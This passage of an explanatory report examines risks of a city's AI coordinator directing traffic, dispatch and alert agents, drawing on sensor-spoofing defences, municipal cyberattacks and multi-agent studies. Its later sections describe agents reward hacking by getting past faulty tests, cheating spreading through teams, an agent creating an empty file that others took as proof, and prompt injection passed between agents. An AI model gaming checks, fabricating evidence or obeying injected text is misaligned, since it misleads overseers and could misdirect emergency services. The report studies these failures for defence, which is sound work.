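Five out of 27 is encouraging, but the test was easy in several ways. The model had only eight routes, between two pairs of starting points and destinations, so most of the city did not affect the result. A city with trips in every direction would probably need more checks. The false reports averaged 30 times the road's capacity, so a simple plausibility check would have rejected them. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not considered false data coordinated across several roads and did not know how well the method would scale to larger networks.

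### Exposing hidden false readings

Trusted sensors can also help reveal false readings that ordinary checks miss. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, proposed a defence in which the system makes small, deliberate changes to its movements and checks how each sensor responds. False data that imitates the system's normal behaviour does not reflect these changes, so it drifts away from the trusted sensors' readings.

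The software uses the trusted sensors to calculate the range of readings that each suspect sensor could give if its data were genuine, and it treats any reading outside that range as false. It chooses the small changes that separate true readings from false ones as fast as possible, within a fixed limit that keeps the disturbance to the system small.

One test used a simulated drone with four sensors, two of which gave false readings at the same time. The false data pulled the drone off course without setting off a standard alarm. With the deliberate changes, the software detected the stronger false data after 0.7 seconds on one sensor and 1.4 seconds on the other. The milder false data took 1.7 and 4.6 seconds to detect in a test limited to five seconds, so subtler interference might have gone undetected.

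The defence needs at least one sensor that nobody has interfered with and an accurate model of how the system moves. It suits a drone, which responds to commands almost at once and predictably. Drivers respond to a changed traffic light more slowly and less predictably, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defence would work in a city.

### Signed readings

Authentication lets the coordinator confirm where a reading came from. Each device attaches a digital signature, a code that only that device can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the reading on the way. Xiao and colleagues rated authentication low for cost, upkeep and the expertise it needs, and gave extra sensors the highest rating for cost and upkeep.

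Signatures also remove the need for at least 3m + 1 computers to tolerate m faulty ones. Suppose the gateway in Port Alder signs its messages and sends "open" to server A and "blocked" to server B. When the servers compare messages, each sees that the gateway signed two conflicting statements. Since only the gateway could have produced them, both servers know that it is faulty and can apply the same rule, such as treating the bridge as blocked. Lamport and colleagues proved that if nobody can forge signatures, the working servers can agree no matter how many of the others are faulty.

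Signatures protect a reading only after the device has taken it. A camera will sign a picture of a convincing fake just as it signs any other picture, and someone who controls the camera can have it sign anything.

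## What happens when a connected component is taken over?

An intruder who controls a device can also sign messages with its key, so a compromised component passes identity checks and can be caught only by checking the content of its messages.

A fooled sensor also passes the identity checks, because it is working properly. But whoever fools it can change only what it measures, and its readings become accurate again once the false input is gone. An intruder who controls a device can send any reading at any time, and can use any rights the device has to command other devices. The intruder may also be able to hide the effects. In July 2026, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers had tampered with industrial controllers in ways that let equipment become unsafe without alerting its operators, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

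Comparing feeds still works against a compromised sensor, since the other detectors on the bridge go on counting cars. Orders such as "Sound the sirens" are harder to check because they aren't measurements that can be compared with other sensors' readings. Software would have to look for a reason, such as a tornado warning, and hold the order back if it found none. This check would cause delays in a real emergency and block any order given for a reason the software had no record of. IPAWS, the federal gateway for public alerts, confirms who sent an alert and that it is in the standard format, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Alert System*. The sender is responsible for the alert's accuracy.

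### Permissions and reach

How much an intruder can do depends on the component's permissions, meaning what other systems allow it to read or change. In Port Alder, someone who controls one road detector can send false readings from one spot. Someone who controls an account in the traffic department can change the signals, one of the five services. The coordinator can change the signals, choose routes for ambulances and fire engines, and issue public alerts, so an intruder who controlled it could give orders to four services. It can only read the camera records, so the intruder could copy footage but not alter it. The slow clock affected all five services until the coordinator detected the jam after three minutes, but an intruder controlling the coordinator could keep the bridge marked "open".

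An intruder who takes control of the coordinator could remove a limit that exists only in its own software, but not one that other equipment enforces. For example, if the traffic signals in Beijing's Haidian district reject any extension longer than 15 seconds, that limit holds whoever controls the AI agent that adjusts them.

An AI agent can also collect more access over time than its job requires, according to *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of guidance from CISA (2026) and its foreign counterparts. The guidance advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access. A city's coordinator is probably more prone to accumulating unneeded access than most software, because every service the city adds needs another permission and removing an old one brings no visible benefit.

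### Dallas and Baltimore

At 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017, all 156 of Dallas's outdoor emergency sirens went off. Staff tried several ways to silence them before deactivating the entire system at 1:17 a.m., according to the City of Dallas' *Update on Dallas sirens* (2017). KERA's *Hacking blamed for late night emergency sirens in Dallas* (2017) reported that the city at first called it a "system malfunction". On Saturday the city announced that someone had hacked the sirens. It did not say publicly how. A simple check on the content of the command to sound them might have flagged it, because Dallas tests its sirens only at noon on the first Wednesday of the month.

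*Hackers Set Off Emergency Sirens Across Dallas* (Morris, 2017) reports that the sirens prompted more than 4,400 calls to 911, with waits of up to six minutes. Nobody is known to have broken into the 911 centre, so the attack affected it through calls from worried residents. Deactivating the siren system also left Dallas without sirens during the Texas tornado season. Officials hoped to restore them by Sunday or Monday, and asked people not to call 911 if they sounded again during the restart.

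On a Sunday morning in 2018, staff in Baltimore discovered a breach in the software that passes a 911 caller's location and other details to dispatchers. The software was down from 8:30 a.m. until 2 a.m. the next day, according to Technical.ly's *Cyber breach against Baltimore’s 911 dispatch system under investigation*. Staff relayed the details by hand during the outage. CBS News' *Hack disrupted Baltimore 911 dispatch system for 17 hours, mayor says* reported that technicians isolated the one affected server and then restored the system.

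The cause was ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The city said it had handled every 911 call, according to CBS News' *Technician Changed Security Settings For Baltimore's Emergency System*. Help may still have been slower, since reading out an address takes longer than sending it electronically, and the city gave no response times for those 17 hours.

### St. Paul

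St. Paul, the capital of Minnesota, tried smaller steps to contain an intruder before shutting down its network. On Friday 25 July 2025, the city's security systems detected suspicious activity. Staff deactivated the accounts involved and isolated the affected servers the same day. They brought in a specialist firm on Saturday and cut off remote access for most employees on Sunday. On Monday they shut down the broader city network, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026).

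St. Paul's police chief said the shutdown was the city's own decision and that it had affected phones, Wi-Fi and internal systems, while 911 stayed fully operational (MPR News, *Some city services still unavailable after St. Paul cyberattack*, 2025). Police sometimes used radios instead of laptops, and libraries and recreation centres put signs on computers that could not go online (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *St. Paul finds low-tech workarounds to keep city running through cyberattack response*, 2025). Residents could not pay water bills online because the city's IT staff had taken the payment system down. Meanwhile, the city was warning them about fake invoices sent in its name (CBS News, *St. Paul, amid cyberattack, warns residents of fraudulent invoices*).

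After a ransomware attack, St. Paul restored emergency phone lines early and other departments' lines later, according to FOX 9's *Most St. Paul services restored following ransomware attack*. Public internet at city buildings returned in mid-September. By 22 October, almost three months after the first alarm, the city had restored 75 per cent of its systems, and a National Guard team had spent 17 days helping, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). Some old applications never came back. The city had meant to replace many of them for years, and it launched a new permit system early to fill part of the gap.

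St. Paul refused to pay a ransom, and on 11 August the intruders published about 43 gigabytes of data from a Parks and Recreation drive. The city reported in July 2026 that its review had found personal information on 12,484 people, including Social Security numbers. The review describes theft and disruption but no orders to traffic lights, pumps or other equipment.

### CodeRED

Local governments across the United States used the CodeRED alert service to call, text and email residents about evacuations, storms and water outages. After an intrusion into the platform of the one company that ran it, customers lost access on 10 November 2025, even though they had not been attacked themselves. CyberScoop's *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack* reported dozens of affected agencies, while *Nationwide CodeRED Outage and Data Breach Update*, from the Douglas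 County Sheriff’s Office in Colorado, reported hundreds.

Crisis24, the company that ran CodeRED, suspended access as a precaution, but it later said that the attack had damaged the platform, and it never reopened the old version. The platform would probably have failed even without the suspension. The IPAWS part of the outage was purely defensive. Many agencies also used CodeRED to send alerts through IPAWS, which disconnected them "out of an abundance of caution", in the words of the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025). This made sense because a stolen account could have sent false alerts under a real county's name. The agencies reported no false alerts in their public statements.

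How much each place lost depended on whether it had another way to reach IPAWS. Fort Worth had a backup and could still send alerts to every phone in an area. South Carolina's agencies could send them through a federal support line, according to SCEMD, the state's emergency management division. According to Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025), the Minnesota county had to ask the state to send them, which was slower, and could not phone residents. It told residents to hang up on any message that appeared to come from the county through CodeRED. Douglas County planned to use social media and knock on doors.

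Crisis24 moved customers to a new platform, which Cambridge, Massachusetts, was using by 11 December, a month after the outage began. The replacement used contact data last saved on 31 March, so it presumably lacked anyone who had signed up in the seven months before the attack. St. Mary's County in Maryland chose a different supplier on 6 January 2026, according to St. Mary's County Government (2026). The county also learned that the stolen data contained no active passwords, names or addresses, although the first warnings had been more alarming, as Conduit Street's *Cybersecurity Incident Prompts Emergency Alert System Transition in St. Mary's County* (2026) reported. This may not be true elsewhere, since the City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Public Safety Agencies Issue CodeRed Emergency Notification System Update* (2025) listed passwords among the exposed data.

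### Disconnecting healthy systems

Much of the disruption in these cases came from the response to the attack. A city that does not know how far an intruder has got cannot tell which systems are healthy, so it disconnects some that may be working properly. In July 2026, Australian and American agencies also told operators of critical infrastructure to isolate vital systems during an attack, or even when the threat is higher than usual, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Cyberattack downs more than 30 water utilities simultaneously* (2026).

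How much a city has to disconnect depends partly on how it built its network. Fort Scott, Kansas, discovered ransomware on 18 August 2026 and shut down City Hall and its core network. The police and the industrial controls kept working because they were already separate (Topping, 2026, *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*). The core network had no internal divisions, so the shutdown also affected machines at the golf course and the airport. The city has since divided it so that staff can isolate one site at a time.

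| City | What staff disconnected | What kept working | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 2018 | One server | 911 calls, with details relayed by hand | About 17 hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota, 2026 | Controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations | Water and sewage, run by hand | About two days |
| Fort Scott, 2026 | Core network | Public safety and industrial controls | Within six days |
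| Lancaster, Ohio, 2026 | City computers | 911, water, sewage and phones | Incomplete after three weeks |
| St. Paul, 2025 | Broader city network | 911, with some police work by radio | 75 per cent of systems in three months |

The cities that disconnected less recovered sooner, but the smaller disconnection may not be the reason. An intruder who gets further into a network forces a wider shutdown and leaves more to repair. St. Paul isolated individual servers on the first day and still had to shut down its network on the fourth. The cities also differ in size, and St. Paul had far more systems to restore than Fort Scott. The clearer benefit of separation is that essential services kept running. Topping (2026) reported in *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline* that Lancaster's 911 and water systems were not directly affected, even though card payments were delayed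 and the recovery was slow.

A coordinator would make this choice harder. If Port Alder's staff suspected an intruder in the coordinator, the safe response would be to disconnect it from every service it could command, including healthy ones. The signals could return to a fixed timetable, but ambulance dispatchers would need the map and radio routines they had used before the coordinator, and they may not have practised them for years.

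### How often intruders command equipment

Most intruders steal data or block access to it. The *Cyber Events Database*, kept by the University of Maryland's research centre CISSM, recorded 13,327 cyber events between 2014 and 2023, and attacks that steal information were more common than those that disrupt operations. ENISA's *Public administration increasingly targeted by DDoS attacks* reports that in the European Union, 60 per cent of incidents in public administration were floods of traffic meant to make a website unreachable. These were usually brief and had little effect. Ransomware and data breaches were rarer but did more damage.

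Only a small fraction of cyberattacks have physical consequences. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 such attacks worldwide in 2025, down from 76 the year before. Most were in manufacturing, transport and other industry. Ransomware caused 23 of the 57. The report includes only publicly reported cases, so the true number is higher. Ginter's employer sells industrial security products, so it benefits if the threat looks large. But Peterson (2026), in an outside analysis of the same data, *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, praised the count and called the numbers very small.

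Even in these cases, the intruders often sent no commands to the equipment. In past years, about 30 per cent of the physical effects came from intruders who took over or disabled industrial equipment. Another 30 per cent came from precautionary shutdowns, 30 per cent from the loss of office computers that the equipment needed, and 10 per cent from trouble at suppliers or customers. For 2025, 65 per cent of the public reports do not give enough detail to identify the cause. If the earlier 30 per cent share for takeovers and disabling held in 2025, intruders would have taken over or disabled equipment in about 17 attacks worldwide.

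The number may be much higher for 2026. In late July, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and the FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the government had not officially named a culprit by mid-August, though experts suspected Iran. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the well and the treatment plant, leaving the town with only the water in its tower. Workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

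Most of the other systems fared better. Minnesota counted a system as affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told PBS that the intruders had taken disruptive action in "a very small number of cases". Plymouth's crews disconnected the compromised controllers and ran the equipment by hand, with no effect on water levels or quality, according to the city and ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

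In both Dallas and Braham, the intruders sent commands to physical devices. The reported harm in Baltimore, St. Paul and the CodeRED outage was lost data or service, which fits the wider pattern. But past figures may understate the risk to a city with a coordinator. Ransomware usually reaches ordinary office computers, most of which cannot control pumps or traffic lights. A coordinator may run on similar computers and be able to control those devices.

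## What changes when the coordinator is a language model directing other AI agents?

A coordinator can give wrong orders without an intruder, and a language model can go wrong in ways that simpler software can't. Port Alder's coordinator stored each road as "open" or "blocked" and applied a fixed rule when two reports disagreed. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can also use reports that fit no category, such as a transcribed phone call or a note from an ambulance crew. It can also assign work to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a map or a messaging system.

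*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, explains that an agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats. When one agent directs others, most of what it observes is text that they wrote. A coordinator might ask a traffic agent about a bridge, a routing agent for a route and an alerts agent for a public message. Each answer becomes part of the text the coordinator uses to make its next decision.

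Suppose Port Alder's traffic agent wrongly reports that Harbour Bridge is open. The routing agent then recommends the bridge for an ambulance, and the alerts agent drafts a message that it has reopened. A fourth agent reads the agents' shared log before approving the plan and finds three entries that agree, although all three come from one mistake. Correcting the traffic agent's report would not correct the other two, and the ambulance recommendation assumes the bridge is open without saying so.

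Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such mistakes in the records of 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, but the failure appeared only much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake in time.

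### How far one false claim travels

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted single false claims in groups of agents and tracked them. They define an *atomic falsehood* as the smallest statement that is wrong by the task's standard. It can contradict outside facts (a factuality error), or it can be contradicted or unsupported by the material the agent received (a faithfulness error). An agent has adopted the falsehood if its output states or relies on it. The group has reached *false consensus* when the share of agents that have adopted the falsehood stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds.

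The researchers used six common frameworks for building groups of agents. Some arranged three or four agents in a chain, some put one agent in charge of the others, and some let all of them read a shared conversation. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, and in the sixth, 89 per cent had. It spread even in groups that included a reviewer. But the notice was in the first agent's own instructions, which an agent has more reason to follow than a message from another agent, so ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily.

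In the two frameworks with an agent in charge, a claim that started with that agent infected the whole group. When a worker started it, the infection rate was 10 per cent in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. A city's coordinator is the agent in charge, so it could stop many of its workers' mistakes but would pass its own to every worker.

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and fitted a contagion model to its spread. In the model, an agent that has adopted the codeword passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability p per round, and drops it with probability q. When all five agents read one another, the best fit was p = 0.37 and q = 0.025. An agent that sees the codeword from one colleague in a given round therefore adopts it with a probability of 37 per cent, and an agent that sees it from four does so with a probability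 of 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84 per cent. If every agent reads k others, the codeword spreads from a small start when kp is greater than q. Here k is 4, and kp is about 60 times q. Because a meaningless codeword makes no claim that an agent could dispute, these figures measure how readily agents copy text, not how readily they accept a falsehood.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that reads each message before delivering it. The program splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of confirmed ones. It passes claims that follow from the record, sends back claims that contradict it to be rewritten, and treats the rest as uncertain. Its fastest mode only labels the uncertain claims, while the strictest checks each one against outside evidence. Across several kinds of planted false claim, 89 per cent of runs in the fastest mode and 94 per cent in the strictest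 ended without the falsehood, compared with only 32 per cent when each agent reviewed its own message before sending it.

When the checks ran without blocking, only 3 per cent of runs ended clean, about the same as with no defence. The full defence took an average of 150 seconds to produce a clean, usable result in its fastest mode and 218 in its strictest, compared with 92 for self-review. The extra minute or two would matter for an ambulance, though not for a weekly report on signal timing.

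### When later agents correct the mistake

In other experiments, errors shrank as they passed from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new answer. In the three-agent chains, an error score from 0 to 1 fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also tracked individual claims and found that the next agent corrected or weakened 54.6 per cent of them and made 7.3 per cent worse.

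Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later agents deleted or altered true details along with false ones. A city's crash report might lose the detail "left lane closed" this way.

The two results are compatible. The mistakes in Jamshidi's chains were about textbook subjects, so a later agent could correct them from its training. The notice in Xie's experiment was about a change of data source, which no agent could check from general knowledge. No model can know from its training whether Harbour Bridge is open at 08:07 either, so I expect an error about it to behave more like the one in Xie's experiment.

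How an error spreads also depends on how each agent responds to it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error. They combined these measurements along the paths messages take to predict how far an error would change the group's final answer. Across six ways of organising a group, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method. They then gave retrieved evidence to the agent their method identified as weakest. Compared with using no retrieved evidence, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and took 16 per cent more text processing. A city could use a similar test to find out which of its agents most needs an independent source. However, the researchers tested on questions with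 known answers, and a city would have to build its own set from past incidents.

### Two sources of false consensus

Reid and colleagues trace false consensus to shared models and to conformity. Agents that have the same model, or similar training or instructions, tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence. Conformity arises because companies train language models to be agreeable to users. In a group, an agent trained this way shifts toward the answer the others seem to accept, and the next agent then sees a larger majority.

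The remedies differ too. Using a range of models addresses the first source. For conformity, Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each has given its own, varying the order in which agents speak, and assigning one agent to dissent.

Using different models does not always help. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. An Anthropic agent went to look for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents treated as proof that the list was real. All four spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

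### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from two companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both got wrong.

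This weakens the case for using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of AI judge also made largely the same errors when they graded the same work.

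Later tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote can't identify which one. Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions, since a convincing wrong option can mislead all the models.

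The models also made similar errors in forecasting, which has no such options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula for correlated sensors, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to about two.

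Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared voting groups chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, at most 4.3 fewer per 100 questions. On the benchmark with that largest reduction, they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered, which might suit a coordinator that can pass undecided cases to a person.

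### Cheating that spreads

Agents can copy false facts from one another, as well as bad methods such as *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, an agent that the coordinator rates on response times might mark incidents as attended before a crew has arrived.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

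Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Part of this effect came from the promise of acceptance, even without an example to copy. Of 68 agents that read a sentence saying code that passed the tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read it.

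Cheating spread between agents even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it was already marked as accepted.

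Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12 per cent. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the habit did not persist in these networks.

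The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. Fourteen of the experiments, including the network experiments, used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

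### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its orders and its data in the same form, as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Someone who can get text to the model may therefore be able to influence what it does without controlling any device or account. Researchers call this *prompt injection*. A city's coordinator would read a lot of text from strangers, including emergency calls, complaints and online forms. A digital signature on such a text would not show whether the model should treat it as an order.

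Using several agents can make this worse. Reid and colleagues warn that language models generally do not question the authority behind a request. An agent with few permissions may pass a request to an agent with many, which then carries it out as if the city had ordered it. They recommend narrowing permissions at every handoff and rechecking authority before each sensitive action.

Xie and colleagues measured how often planted text reached the final result, although they tested false claims and not hidden orders. Claims inserted in plain form rarely got through. Disguised ones did so in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth. Self-review barely helped against the disguised claims, with at best 19 per cent of runs ending clean. The claim-checking program kept 58 to 100 per cent of runs clean, depending on the framework and mode. A message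 filter and a set of rules about which agent may act next also kept many runs clean, but mostly by stopping the work. At most 6 per cent of runs with either defence produced a clean, usable result.

Even the best of these figures would leave a city exposed, because an attacker who fails can try again. The real risk may also be higher, since the researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

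### Contradictions that fixed rules miss

There is still a case for using a language model. While Port Alder's slow clock kept Harbour Bridge marked "open", a caller might have phoned to say that two cars had just crashed there. The coordinator's fixed rule compared only reports from detectors and patrol officers, so it would have ignored the call. A language model could use the call and also infer that a bridge with stationary traffic is unlikely to be clear.

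Jamshidi and colleagues have some evidence for this ability. They scored claims in two ways, by matching them against reference facts and asking a language model to judge them. Without the model's judgement, the error score of the final answers rose from 0.272 to 0.314, because matching alone missed claims that were plausible but unsupported. Without the matching, the score rose to 0.301. The two methods caught different errors, so a city would do better with both.

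In the study of 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues also used a language model to read the records, and it found the contradicting evidence that the agents had left unused. Unlike the agents, it saw the whole record, was told that the run had failed and had no other task. The researchers conclude that independent judges assigned to read unused evidence could have caught most of the errors. Although the study wasn't designed to test this, the result suggests that agents miss contradictions more because checking isn't their task than because they can't recognise them.

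### From office tasks to streets

Nearly all of these experiments used factual questions, programming problems or office work. I know of no city that has published results from a language model directing other agents in traffic control or dispatch.

The findings would apply only if the agents exchanged free text, as they did in most of the tests. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed forms instead, which would remove some of the risk. If the traffic agent can only enter a road, a status, a time and a source, its report has little room for a hidden instruction, and a missing time is obvious. But an agent can wrongly report a road as open in a form as easily as in a sentence, and a coordinator limited to forms would lose much of the benefit of using a language model.

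For a false premise to persist, the agents would also have to lack fresh evidence or fail to use it. Agents answering a question about black holes mostly have each other's answers, but a city's detectors send new readings every few seconds, which could expose the error within a minute or so. Those readings may not be enough, because most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied also contained contradicting evidence.

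The experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because most of them scored the final answer, after every agent had finished. Jamshidi's second and third agents had time to correct the first one's mistake, but a city that acts on each report as it arrives may have sent the ambulance before the correction.

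## Can the people in the control room stop a false alarm?

The usual safeguard against a machine's false alarm is to have a person check it before anyone acts. Baltimore County, Maryland, had this safeguard on 20 October 2025, when gun-detection software raised an alarm about a student at Kenwood High School. Staff cancelled the alarm within two minutes, but police still arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation and handcuffed him.

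### The alert at Kenwood

The county's schools use software from Omnilert to search images from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's staff review the stronger matches before passing them to the school system, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The school system's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it.

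Taki Allen, who was 16, had been eating crisps while waiting with friends for a lift home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it.
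- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours are over, the officer calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

In *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, a local television report by WMAR, Allen recalled about eight police cars and officers pointing guns at him. He and three friends sued the company, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. They allege that police handcuffed and searched all four, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them.

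The safety department decides how to handle alerts, and principals receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes", in the school system's words. But the cancellation arrived as a separate message and did not remove the alert. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings of the state's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and then hearing from police that they had cleared the grounds.

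Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal's report went to the precinct by a different route, and officers set off even though their own department had helped cancel the alert. The inspector general noted that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

The principal's call also made a cancelled camera alert look like a new report from a person. A coordinator could likewise count the alert and the call as two sources, although both came from one image.

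The school system and Omnilert both maintained that the technology had worked as intended. That is fair for each part taken separately, since the software is meant to flag possible guns and the reviewers corrected it quickly. The failure was in communication between the reviewers and everyone else who had received the alert.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which analyzes objects and not a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which a finding about the software does not settle.

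### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. No AI was involved. A night-shift supervisor had run a surprise drill for the incoming day shift, playing a recording that contained both the word "exercise" and the phrase "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The employee at the alert terminal sent the warning at 8:07 a.m. and later claimed to have believed the threat was real.

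The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, according to *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Cancelling stopped radio and television stations from repeating the warning and kept it from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range. It did not notify people who already had the warning, and they received a correction on their phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

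Of those 38 minutes, staff took five to cancel the alert and another 14 before they first phoned FEMA, the federal agency that runs IPAWS. Nobody answered, and they needed four more minutes to reach someone. Writing and sending the correction took the remaining 15. The state already had the authority to send a correction without asking FEMA. Staff told the inspector general that they knew this, but had thought it wise to seek advice on the right type of message after such a severe alert.

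They needed advice because nobody had planned for the situation. The drill checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), an FCC official's testimony to a Senate committee. Staff had to create a template for the correction message that morning. The agency announced the error on social media at 8:20, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, but people sheltering from a missile would have had to check there to see it.

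The employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert was the only one who thought the drill was real, so McGinnis concluded that requiring another officer's approval would have prevented the alert. The supervisor who should have been watching had misunderstood which shift was taking part and was out of the room. The agency introduced a two-person rule within weeks, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

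Nobody further along could have caught the mistake, because FEMA's staff can't tell whether a state meant to send a given alert, and phone companies and broadcasters have no discretion to question one. Everyone who knew the alert was false was in the room where it started.

### A motorcycle and an SUV

Police in Aurora, Colorado, had the information they needed to reject a false alarm but did not look at it. On 2 August 2020, a plate reader at a junction alerted them to a blue SUV. Its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana, according to KPBS (2021), a public broadcaster. The readers searched by number alone, not by state or vehicle type. Sentinel Colorado reported that officers did not check the plate in a national database, which would have shown that neither the state nor the vehicle matched.

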